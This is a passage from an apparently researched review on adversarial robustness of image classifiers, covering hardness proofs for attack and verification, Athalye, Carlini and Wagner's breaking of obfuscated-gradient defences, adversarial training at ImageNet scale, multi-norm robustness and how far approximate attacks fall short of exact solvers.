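3. For each element, the network takes the largest gadget output among the sets that contain the element.
4. The final output is the smallest of these values over all elements, and a positive output counts as an error.

The output becomes positive only if every element belongs to a set whose input the attacker has raised above 1 − 1/d. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to the inputs, so if the smallest cover has k sets, the radius is k(1 − 1/d). For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {1, 4}, two sets are enough to cover all four elements, and the radius is 2 × ¾ = 1.5. An algorithm that approximated the radius would approximate the size of the smallest cover almost equally well. Earlier work had shown that approximating this size within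 a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for n elements is NP-hard.

The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit, so it does not give a minimum error for a network of any fixed size. As an illustration of scale, ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons, and an error by this factor would mean reporting an adversarial example at distance 9.2 when there is another at distance 1. In the proof, however, n is the number of elements in the set-cover problem, which is smaller than the number of neurons. If the number of neurons is at most some fixed power of n, approximation within a logarithmic factor is still intractable, but the constant in front of the logarithm is smaller than the theorem's wording suggests.

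The proof also depends on the restriction to ℓ1. With an ℓ∞ budget, raising all the inputs uses no more of the budget than raising one, so the radius of this network no longer depends on the size of the smallest cover. The proof therefore does not establish hardness for ℓ∞, the norm that adversarial training uses most. For the fixed-budget problem, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because such an approximation would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already hard.

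P ≠ NP only excludes polynomial running times, and an algorithm that took n^(log n) steps might still be usable. To exclude such algorithms too, Weng and colleagues use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some constant δ > 0. If this is true, then for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm with a running time of 2^(o(n^c)), which includes n^(log n), achieves the same approximation.

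### Attacking, certifying and training

People sometimes use "adversarial robustness is NP-hard" for three different problems. Marro and Lombardi place each of them in a different complexity class:

| Problem | Logical form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Find an adversarial example | there is a δ that fools the network | NP-complete |
| Prove that none exists | every δ leaves the answer unchanged | coNP-complete |
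| Find weights that make the network robust at x | there are weights such that every δ leaves the answer unchanged | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

coNP is the mirror image of NP, containing the problems in which every "no" has a short proof. An exact attack is also a complete verifier, but attacking and certifying differ in the evidence they leave behind. An adversarial example is short and anyone can check it. But if NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, then for some robust networks no short certificate exists in any format. Certification can therefore be impractical even for someone who has already spent unlimited time finding the proof, because the proof itself may be too long to check.

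Σ₂ᵖ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes with NP on its first level. Its problems resemble deciding whether a chess player has a move after which every reply loses. Theorists believe the hardest of them would remain intractable even with an instant solver for NP problems. In adversarial training, such a solver would find an adversarial example whenever one exists, but choosing the weights would still be intractable in the worst case, even with a single training example.

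This theorem assumes that some weights are forbidden. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because a network with all its weights at zero gives the same answer everywhere and is perfectly robust. Marro and Lombardi allow any rule about valid weights that a computer can check in polynomial time. Their proof builds a network whose adjustable weights represent the variables of a logical formula. Someone who trains an image classifier has far more freedom, and can also switch to a larger network if the first one is hard to train.

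Learning involves a further difficulty, because the learner sees only a sample of the data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible explanations for why known classifiers are vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much data.
- Finding one takes too much computation.
- Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

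They give evidence that a shortage of data is not the obstacle to robustness. For a broad set of tasks, they prove that if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, though the search may take exponential time.

They then construct a task for which computation is the obstacle. A simple linear classifier performs well on unaltered examples, and a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to learn a classifier that withstands large perturbations. But learning to withstand even small perturbations takes exponentially many steps for any "statistical query" algorithm. Such an algorithm uses only averages of functions over the data distribution, each known to within a small error, rather than individual examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, fits this description because a gradient is an average over examples.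 Adversarial training does too, except that it averages over altered examples.

The result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, but it covers only statistical-query algorithms. It excludes nearest-neighbour classifiers, although Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail on the task too. They also note that the only known problems with exponential statistical-query lower bounds that other algorithms can solve quickly involve linear equations over finite fields. A greater limitation is that the task is artificial. Its two classes differ mainly in a hidden, randomly chosen subspace, where their distributions closely resemble ordinary Gaussian noise. The theorem shows that computational limits can prevent robust learning, but leaves open whether they do so for photographs.

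### The worst-case objection

All these hardness proofs rely on networks designed to be difficult. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a logical formula, and the problem can be NP-complete even if it is easy for almost every network in use. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise. They still expect the problem to be hard in practice, because trained networks can compute functions as complex as logical formulas, and because problems of the form "there is … such that every …" tend to be much harder for real solvers than plain satisfiability.

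Training is a good reason for caution about inferring practical difficulty from worst-case hardness. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that training a ReLU network optimally is complete for a class called ∃ℝ, which is at least as hard as NP. Yet people routinely train large networks, because gradient descent finds weights that are good enough. Unlike with attacks, a developer can check the result of training on held-out data, whereas a failed attack leaves the developer unable to tell how much it missed.

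Katz and colleagues' experiments also support the objection. They proved safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, although that many ReLUs can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search.

Theory explains some of this success. Sälzer and Lange show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, since a solver can try every on/off pattern and solve a linear program for each. When ε is small, many ReLUs in a larger network stay on or stay off for every allowed change, so they behave linearly and the solver only has to try patterns for the others. With 10 undecided ReLUs, there are at most 1,024 patterns. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the network and on ε, and a larger ε usually leaves more ReLUs undecided.

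Other restrictions make the problem easy for networks of any size. Purely linear networks are the clearest example, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that this requires knowing the weights exactly. If each weight may vary within a narrow range, verifying the same networks becomes ∃ℝ-complete. Marro and Lombardi also cite 2019 work on classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold, which gives a polynomial-time method that either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. None of these restricted models could seriously replace a deep image classifier.

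### Networks with few inputs

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and a verifier can check these regions one by one. Froese and colleagues give the running time of this method as n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the network, for n hidden neurons, ℓ layers and d inputs. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the first factor is a million for two inputs and 10¹⁵ for five. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it far exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the number of possible on/off patterns of the neurons.

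Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can keep the power of n in its running time fixed as the number of inputs grows. They also show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, checking all the regions is essentially the best possible method. Depth is a separate source of difficulty. If the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether the output can be positive is NP-hard even for a network with one input.

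A verifier has to cover all 3,072 dimensions around each image, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change every pixel independently. Researchers often assume that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, but this does not make verification tractable, since the attacker's changes can move an image off that surface.

### Does random noise remove the hard cases?

The simplex method for linear programming has an exponential worst case but is fast in practice. The standard explanation is that its bad cases are fragile. If an adversary chooses the problem and a little random noise then disturbs every number in it, the expected running time becomes polynomial. Hard networks might be fragile in the same way, since the constructions above rely on exact weights such as ½ and 1, which training never produces.

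*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a technical report, studies networks with one hidden layer and original weights between −1 and 1, after independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias. It proves that no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every original network, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems.

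The proof avoids fragile cases by starting from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is already NP-hard. With 6,000 clauses, the network's maximum output is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 otherwise, and the verifier has to decide whether it exceeds 1,900. On average the noise shifts the output by no more than about 54 at any input, which is less than the gap of at least 100 between this threshold and the maximum output in either case. Both the gap and the shift grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so larger formulas are not more fragile.

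Soltanalian's theorem removes one general reason to expect the problem to be easy for trained networks, which is that their weights are irregular, but he does not claim that it is hard for typical trained networks. A trained network differs from a designed network with noise added, and the way training shapes it could still make the problem easy. Marro and Lombardi say that average-case proofs remain very difficult outside a few special settings, so the evidence for trained networks has to come from running solvers and attacks on them.

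### When the trainer is dishonest

Worst-case networks can also be built deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor that lets anyone who knows a secret change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the customer has no efficient way to tell this classifier from one trained honestly.

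If the customer can only submit inputs and observe the answers, the result applies to any kind of classifier and requires only that secure digital signatures exist. If the customer can also read the weights, the result covers only particular training methods based on random features and needs more specific hardness assumptions. In that case, the company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

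The backdoor matters for certification when a training method normally produces robust classifiers but allows such a backdoor. The honest classifier is then robust, while the tampered one has an adversarial example near every input. A fast verifier that certified the honest classifier and rejected the tampered one could efficiently tell them apart, which the cryptography rules out. A fast verifier that never issues a false certificate must therefore refuse to certify either classifier. Most verifiers read the weights, so this limit applies to them only for training methods where the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read the weights. It also follows that if such a verifier can certify the networks that a training method honestly produces, nobody can use that method to hide this kind of backdoor from someone who runs the verifier.

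## What Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018

By 2018 researchers routinely tested defences with PGD or similar attacks that take many gradient steps, and several new defences seemed to survive. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine papers that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine reported robustness in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence, but not the outcome of any random choices the defence makes while classifying an image. They left out two papers with provable guarantees and one that considered only attackers without access to the network.

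Seven of the nine methods relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially, under each paper's own rules for the attacker.

| Method | What it does | Images | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of bits | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs whose distances to other examples look abnormal | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
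| Input transformations | crop, compress or rebuild the image first | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off hidden units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | swaps the image for the closest one a generative model can produce | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
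| PGD adversarial training | trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on one-step examples and on examples made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is about 8 of 255 levels. The ℓ2 budgets here are averages per pixel, so they cannot be compared with those given earlier. Some of the papers also combined their method with adversarial training, but the table gives the accuracy of the method alone. The designers of the local intrinsic dimensionality method told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

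### How gradients stop working

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients do not lead attacks to them. It can arise by accident during training. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, and they distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step such as rounding. Suppose a classifier rounds both coordinates of its input to the nearest tenth and then computes the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 0.7. At (0.7, 0.2) the score is 0.6. A tiny change to the input doesn't alter the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. But the point (0.64, 0.26) rounds to (0.6, 0.3), where the score is −0.1 and the classifier is wrong. The rounding stops PGD from working, yet it reduces the ℓ∞ change needed to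 cause an error from about 0.086 to just over 0.05.

The attacker can get around this by replacing the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, while keeping the real step when computing the network's answer. In the example, treating rounding as if it changed nothing restores the gradient (3, −4), which leads to the error. The same method also defeated JPEG compression, one of the input transformations in the table.

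Stochastic gradients occur when a defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the network under one set of choices, and the resulting change may fail under the next. The designers of stochastic activation pruning, one such defence, had tested it only with single-step gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged gradients over many random draws to find a change that works on average, and found that ten draws per step were enough against this defence.

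The designers of random resizing and padding had tested it by attacking a small set of fixed resizings together. The network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. The designers dismissed an attack on a wider range of resizings as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues ran one, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

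Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a network many times in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient through such a loop is a product with one factor per pass. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷. An attacker can't use gradients of either size. PixelDefend uses a loop of this kind to clean its inputs. Its designers reported 46% accuracy with an ordinarily trained classifier and considered an attack on the whole system too difficult and computationally demanding. Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy to 9% by using a smooth approximation in place of the cleaning step. An attacker can also search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

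Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN. They found adversarial examples among the images that its generative model can produce, and these needed changes only 1.46 times as large, on average, as those that fool an undefended network. If the defence always found the generated image closest to its input, it would return these examples unchanged and the classifier would get them wrong. But its search is imperfect and returns different images, which makes the attack fail. A second attack, designed for the defence as it actually runs, succeeded on 45% of images. The defence's success on the other 55% therefore depends partly on errors in its own search.

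### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An attack that can correct its course after each step should do at least as well as one that cannot, so a worse result suggests that it has got stuck at a point where the loss is higher than at neighbouring points but far from the maximum.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the network's weights, succeed more often than white-box attacks. Anyone who knows the weights can also run every black-box attack, so extra knowledge should never hurt.
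- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, an attacker can turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog, and no useful classifier can go on answering "cat".
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an error, a competent search should have found one too.
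- A much larger budget does not increase the success rate. The larger region contains the smaller one, so every old adversarial example remains available and there should be many new ones.

Some of the original papers already contained these signs. Defense-GAN's designers attacked it with no limit on the ℓ2 size of the change to each image, but fooled the most vulnerable version on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. An unlimited attack on the local intrinsic dimensionality method did not succeed on any image.

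When a supposedly weaker attack succeeds more often than the main one, the accuracy reported for the main attack is certainly too high, because that attack missed some adversarial examples. The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence that the reported accuracy is right, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not catch every case. The network with 20 coordinates, described earlier, passes all five tests despite having an error within a budget of 1. At that budget the gradient leads both FGSM and PGD away from the error, so FGSM does no better than PGD. A black-box attack that estimates the local slope moves in the same wrong direction. A hundred thousand random samples almost certainly miss the tiny error region. Once the budget exceeds 2, the attacks succeed, as they should.

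For this reason Athalye and colleagues use the tests to supplement adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. If the designers change the defence after a test, they need a new adaptive attack. The researchers also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Two attacks that each leave 80% accuracy can together leave as little as 60% if they succeed on different images.

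### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that fills up as the value rises. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, to which Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), gives a second motive, which is that a change too small to cross a level has no effect, so 0.72 and 0.75 have the same code. But with ten levels and a budget of 0.031, an attacker can change the code of more than half of all possible pixel values.

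Bits cannot change gradually, so the usual form of PGD doesn't apply. The designers built their own attack for encoded inputs and used it both to train the network and to test it. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, the encoded network's accuracy under this attack was 50% without adversarial training and 80% with adversarial training that used seven attack steps. This looked like a large advance on adversarial training without the encoding.

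| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | not applicable | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy, then attacked the same kind of network using a smooth approximation of the encoding, which reduced it to 30%. The encoding alone gave no measurable benefit over an ordinary network.

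The designers' own results had already ruled out 80% as the true figure. When they tested the encoded network on adversarial examples made for a standard adversarially trained one, its accuracy fell to 67%, so the true figure could be no higher than that. This was also a clear case of a black-box attack beating a white-box one.

Athalye and colleagues attribute this result to training against a comparatively weak attack, which gave the network no chance to adapt to the changes that a stronger attack finds. This is plausible, but the comparison with ordinary adversarial training doesn't isolate the cause, because the two networks differ in both the encoding and the attack used during training. Both 30% and 47% are also upper bounds, so the experiment doesn't strictly prove that the encoded network is less robust. It does establish that a network can score 80% on the attack it trained against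 when its true robust accuracy is at most 30%.

### The result for adversarial training

The two methods that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The claims for cascade adversarial training held up because they were modest. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported about 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. PGD adversarial training keeps over 70% at that budget.

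The attacks reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 47% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, which did not invalidate the original claims. Athalye and colleagues believe that PGD adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients. Gradient attacks on the network succeed on many images, and Mądry and colleagues had run all the tests for warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

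Mądry and colleagues had already reported 45.8% under 20-step PGD with almost the same budget, so the 47% did not tighten the bound. The result is valuable because a team that had just broken seven other methods tried to do better and failed. Later attacks have lowered the figure slightly, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the network at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

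Athalye and colleagues add two reservations about adversarial training. Earlier work had found it difficult to do at the scale of ImageNet, and training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives limited protection against attacks under other norms.

### Adversarial training at ImageNet scale

Adversarial training on ImageNet is now routine but still slow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that training a robust network can take 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one. They reduced the computation by doing most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, followed by a short stage on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a trial on a smaller network, halving the width and height of the images in the first stage saved 75% of the computation and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%.

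Their largest network has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion images. Its ImageNet accuracy is 71.0% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and Wang and colleagues report 83.9% on unaltered images. The 71.0% is not directly comparable with Mądry and colleagues' result, because the usual ImageNet budget is half the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

Most of the robust ImageNet networks perform considerably worse. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 30 listed on RobustBench and found a mean robust accuracy of 46.69% at the same budget. The best reached 62.12%, with 78.80% on unaltered images. The 30 networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks with the same architecture. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the list may understate what is now possible.

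Researchers no longer need to train adversarially trained networks themselves. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step PGD and another 17 from RobustBench.

### Robustness under other norms

The weakness under other norms has proved more stubborn, and theory gives one reason why. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a task with two labels, +1 and −1, and two sources of information about the label:

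- One strong feature equals the label most of the time.
- Each of d weak features is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sum of the weak features averages 300 when the label is +1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is almost always correct. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower every weak feature at once, which reduces the sum by 600 and moves its average to −300, but it can hardly affect the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it cannot shift the sum by more than 2. Whether a classifier relies on the strong feature or on the sum, it is vulnerable to one of the attackers. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error rates against the two attackers average at least 50%, so no classifier does better than always guessing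 the same label.

They caution that the task is much simpler than tasks with real data, so the theorem doesn't show that the same choice is unavoidable for photographs. The conflict was milder in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training against several kinds of change at once usually gave accuracy 5 to 10 percentage points lower than training against each kind alone.

Their experiments on MNIST also qualify Athalye and colleagues' view that adversarial training does not mask gradients. A network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ examples together seemed robust to all three under gradient attacks, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that do not use gradients. It was truly robust only to ℓ∞ changes and masked its gradients for the other two norms.

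Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) found a starker example in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They trained an MNIST network on ℓ∞ adversarial examples and attacked it with ℓ2 changes of length up to 4. Its accuracy was 92.8% under PGD but 0% under an attack that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They concede that changes of length 4 are large enough to be visible, and they did not see the same effect on CIFAR-10.

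Scale has also improved robustness to attacks in norms not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-parameter network only on ℓ∞ examples, yet it beat the previous best results for ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 percentage points in ℓ2 and 13 in ℓ1. Its accuracy was still only 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports the same weakness in models from RobustBench. Across ten of them, accuracy under the worst of several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points below accuracy under ℓ∞ alone, and ℓ1 attacks reduced the accuracy of ℓ∞-trained models the most.

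Researchers who train for several norms now often report union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all three of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest of the three separate accuracies, as *S2O* (2026) points out. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialised networks, reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 15.86%. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, it reports 39.65%, against 37.52% for the best earlier method. Athalye and colleagues' second reservation therefore still applies in 2026.

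### Does the study show that finding the best attack is intractable?

Finlay and colleagues describe an attack as a search for the smallest change that causes an error. They write that "Finding the optimal attack is intractable" and cite Athalye and colleagues. This is true of ReLU networks in general, but the support comes from the hardness proofs that began with *Reluplex*. Athalye and colleagues neither prove nor claim any result about computational complexity.

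Two passages in their paper may have prompted the citation. One describes attacks as iterative methods that try to find either a small change that causes an error or a change that raises the loss. We can infer from this that the methods can fail, but not whether a better algorithm exists. The other is the remark about the asymmetry between attacker and defender. That asymmetry concerns what each side has to show, and it would remain even if a fast algorithm could always find the closest adversarial example.

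The experiments are not evidence of hardness either. For the six methods that Athalye and colleagues broke completely, finding adversarial examples took fairly little computation. Their attacks used between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps, and even the 50,000-step search for adversarial examples among Defense-GAN's generated images took less than a minute per image. The original evaluators had missed these examples because their attacks did not suit the defences. A hardness proof is about networks on which every fast algorithm fails, but a fast algorithm succeeded on these networks.

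Finlay and colleagues could have cited the study to support a practical warning that nobody should assume an available attack is the best one. In seven of nine papers from a leading conference, experienced researchers had overestimated robustness, sometimes by 50 percentage points or more. But Athalye and colleagues compared attacks only with other attacks, never with the true worst case, so we cannot tell from their results how far the 47% for adversarial training lies above the true figure.

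## How far approximate attacks fall short of the best attack

To measure what an attack misses on a small network, researchers can use an exact solver to find the closest adversarial example and compare it with the attack's result. On a large network, nobody can compute the closest example, so researchers can only check whether a stronger attack finds more. But the early argument that PGD misses little relied on comparing PGD runs with each other.

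### Restarting PGD 100,000 times

If PGD often got stuck at poor local maxima of the loss, its results would depend on where it started. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget until the loss stopped rising, on both an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one. The final losses for each image were close together, with none far above the rest.

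The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the loss dipped between them. The region therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues compare this to ordinary training, where gradient descent is thought to reach many different sets of weights with similar losses. They conclude that gradient methods can handle the inner maximisation in practice, although it looks intractable in theory.

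The experiment cannot exclude isolated maxima with much higher loss, as they concede, but it does limit how easily PGD could reach one. If PGD reached such a maximum from a share p of all starting points, 100,000 restarts would all miss it with probability (1 − p)^100,000, which is below 5% once p exceeds 0.00003. So for these ten images, PGD probably reaches any much higher maximum from fewer than 3 in 100,000 starting points. The network with 20 coordinates described earlier would still pass this test, because PGD reaches its error from only about one starting point in a trillion.

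Ten images also say little about a whole test set. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network on all the test digits, with a budget of 0.3, extra steps and restarts made a clear difference:

| PGD steps | Starts per digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, so the strongest of these attacks caused about 950 new errors on the 10,000 digits. The weakest missed at least 390 of those, or two in five. The losses can still be tightly clustered, because a slightly higher loss is enough to turn a correct answer into an error on a digit near the decision boundary.

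### Provably closest adversarial examples

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the changes an attack finds with the smallest changes that would work. They trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for the exact solver Reluplex, and a second copy with PGD adversarial training. For each of ten test images, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 cases per network.

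Each search began with the Carlini-Wagner attack, an iterative gradient method that minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for not yet reaching the wrong label. The solver then tested smaller distances by bisection. It stopped when the largest distance it had proved safe and the smallest distance known to fail were within 0.001 of each other.

In the cases the solver finished for both networks, the closest adversarial example in the ℓ∞ norm was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues take this as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that gradient attacks are close to the best possible, and as a justification for using them in adversarial training.

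The gap was often much larger in individual cases. In many of them, the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact results were between 21% and 47% better than the attack's, depending on the wrong label. If an attack finds an error at distance 0.10 and the true minimum is 0.06, an evaluator relying on it will wrongly count the image as robust at a budget of 0.08.

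The errors came from local minima. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the closest adversarial example. When Carlini and colleagues took a small step from the original image towards the known closest example before running gradient descent, the descent converged to that example. Taking random steps first did not help much, which is a reason for caution about the evidence from PGD restarts.

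When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for many of the others. An image's robust radius is the smallest of its nine distances, so had the errors been independent, one accurate result among the nearest labels would often have been enough to get the radius about right.

In the 35 cases the solver finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this, because the solver proved that no closer adversarial example exists, to within 0.001. At least on this network, then, adversarial training did more than make adversarial examples harder to find. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the closest adversarial example was nearer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

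The attack alone would have given nearly the same comparison, because it overestimated both distances by a similar proportion. Its average distances in the 35 cases were 0.042 and 0.18, which differ by a factor of 4.3.

These 35 cases are not typical of the 90. The solver ran out of time on 52 cases for the ordinary network but only 9 for the adversarially trained one, and Carlini and colleagues could not explain the difference. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the solved cases and 0.063 over all 90, which implies about 0.078 in the unsolved ones. The solver finished mostly in cases where an adversarial example was close by. Over all 90 cases, the attack's average distance rose from 0.063 on the ordinary network to 0.219 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of only 3.5, so the 4.2 probably overstates the benefit of adversarial training somewhat. Ten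 images and one tiny architecture are also a narrow basis for general claims, and Carlini and colleagues limit their conclusions to the networks and inputs they tested.

### Exact answers for whole test sets

Tjeng and colleagues used a faster solver to determine, for several networks, whether each of the 10,000 MNIST test digits has an adversarial example within the budget. The first four rows below are for networks of one architecture, trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last row is for a network trained on PGD examples. The final column gives the share of digits for which PGD failed to find an adversarial example when one existed within the budget, counting only digits that the network classifies correctly when unaltered.

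| Training | ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable digits PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable bound | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Provable bound | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Provable bound | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Provable bound | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |

The two accuracies look close in most rows because most digits are robust, and an attack cannot give a wrong answer on those. PGD does much worse on the vulnerable digits, missing a larger share of them as the budget grows. The only adversarially trained network here with a complete set of exact answers has a small budget, so the table does not show whether PGD would miss as large a share on such a network at 0.3 or 0.4.

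Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which digits PGD misses. They ran it once per digit from a random start and grouped the digits by true radius, the distance to the closest adversarial example. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was well below ε, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in a part of the region from which the gradient leads to an error. That part is probably small when the closest error is near the edge of the region.

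They point out that a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the budget would therefore look robust under PGD without being robust, and that someone could train a network to have this property.

On CIFAR-10, their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 23.48% under PGD, and the solver bounded its true accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71%. The gap is small in absolute terms, but the network classified only 27.07% of unaltered images correctly, so there were few correct answers for an attack to overturn.

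Marro and Lombardi made the largest comparison of distances. They trained nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, using three architectures and three training methods, and attacked each network on about 2,250 test images. They ran seven attacks on each image, including PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and plain random noise, and kept the nearest misclassified input that any of them found. They then computed the true ℓ∞ radius with Tjeng and colleagues' solver. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

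On average, the attacks overestimated the true distance by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. The errors were regular enough that a straight line fitted to the attacks' distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. On MNIST, the true distance could be predicted almost as well from three well-chosen attacks as from all seven, and leaving out FGSM and random noise made practically no difference.

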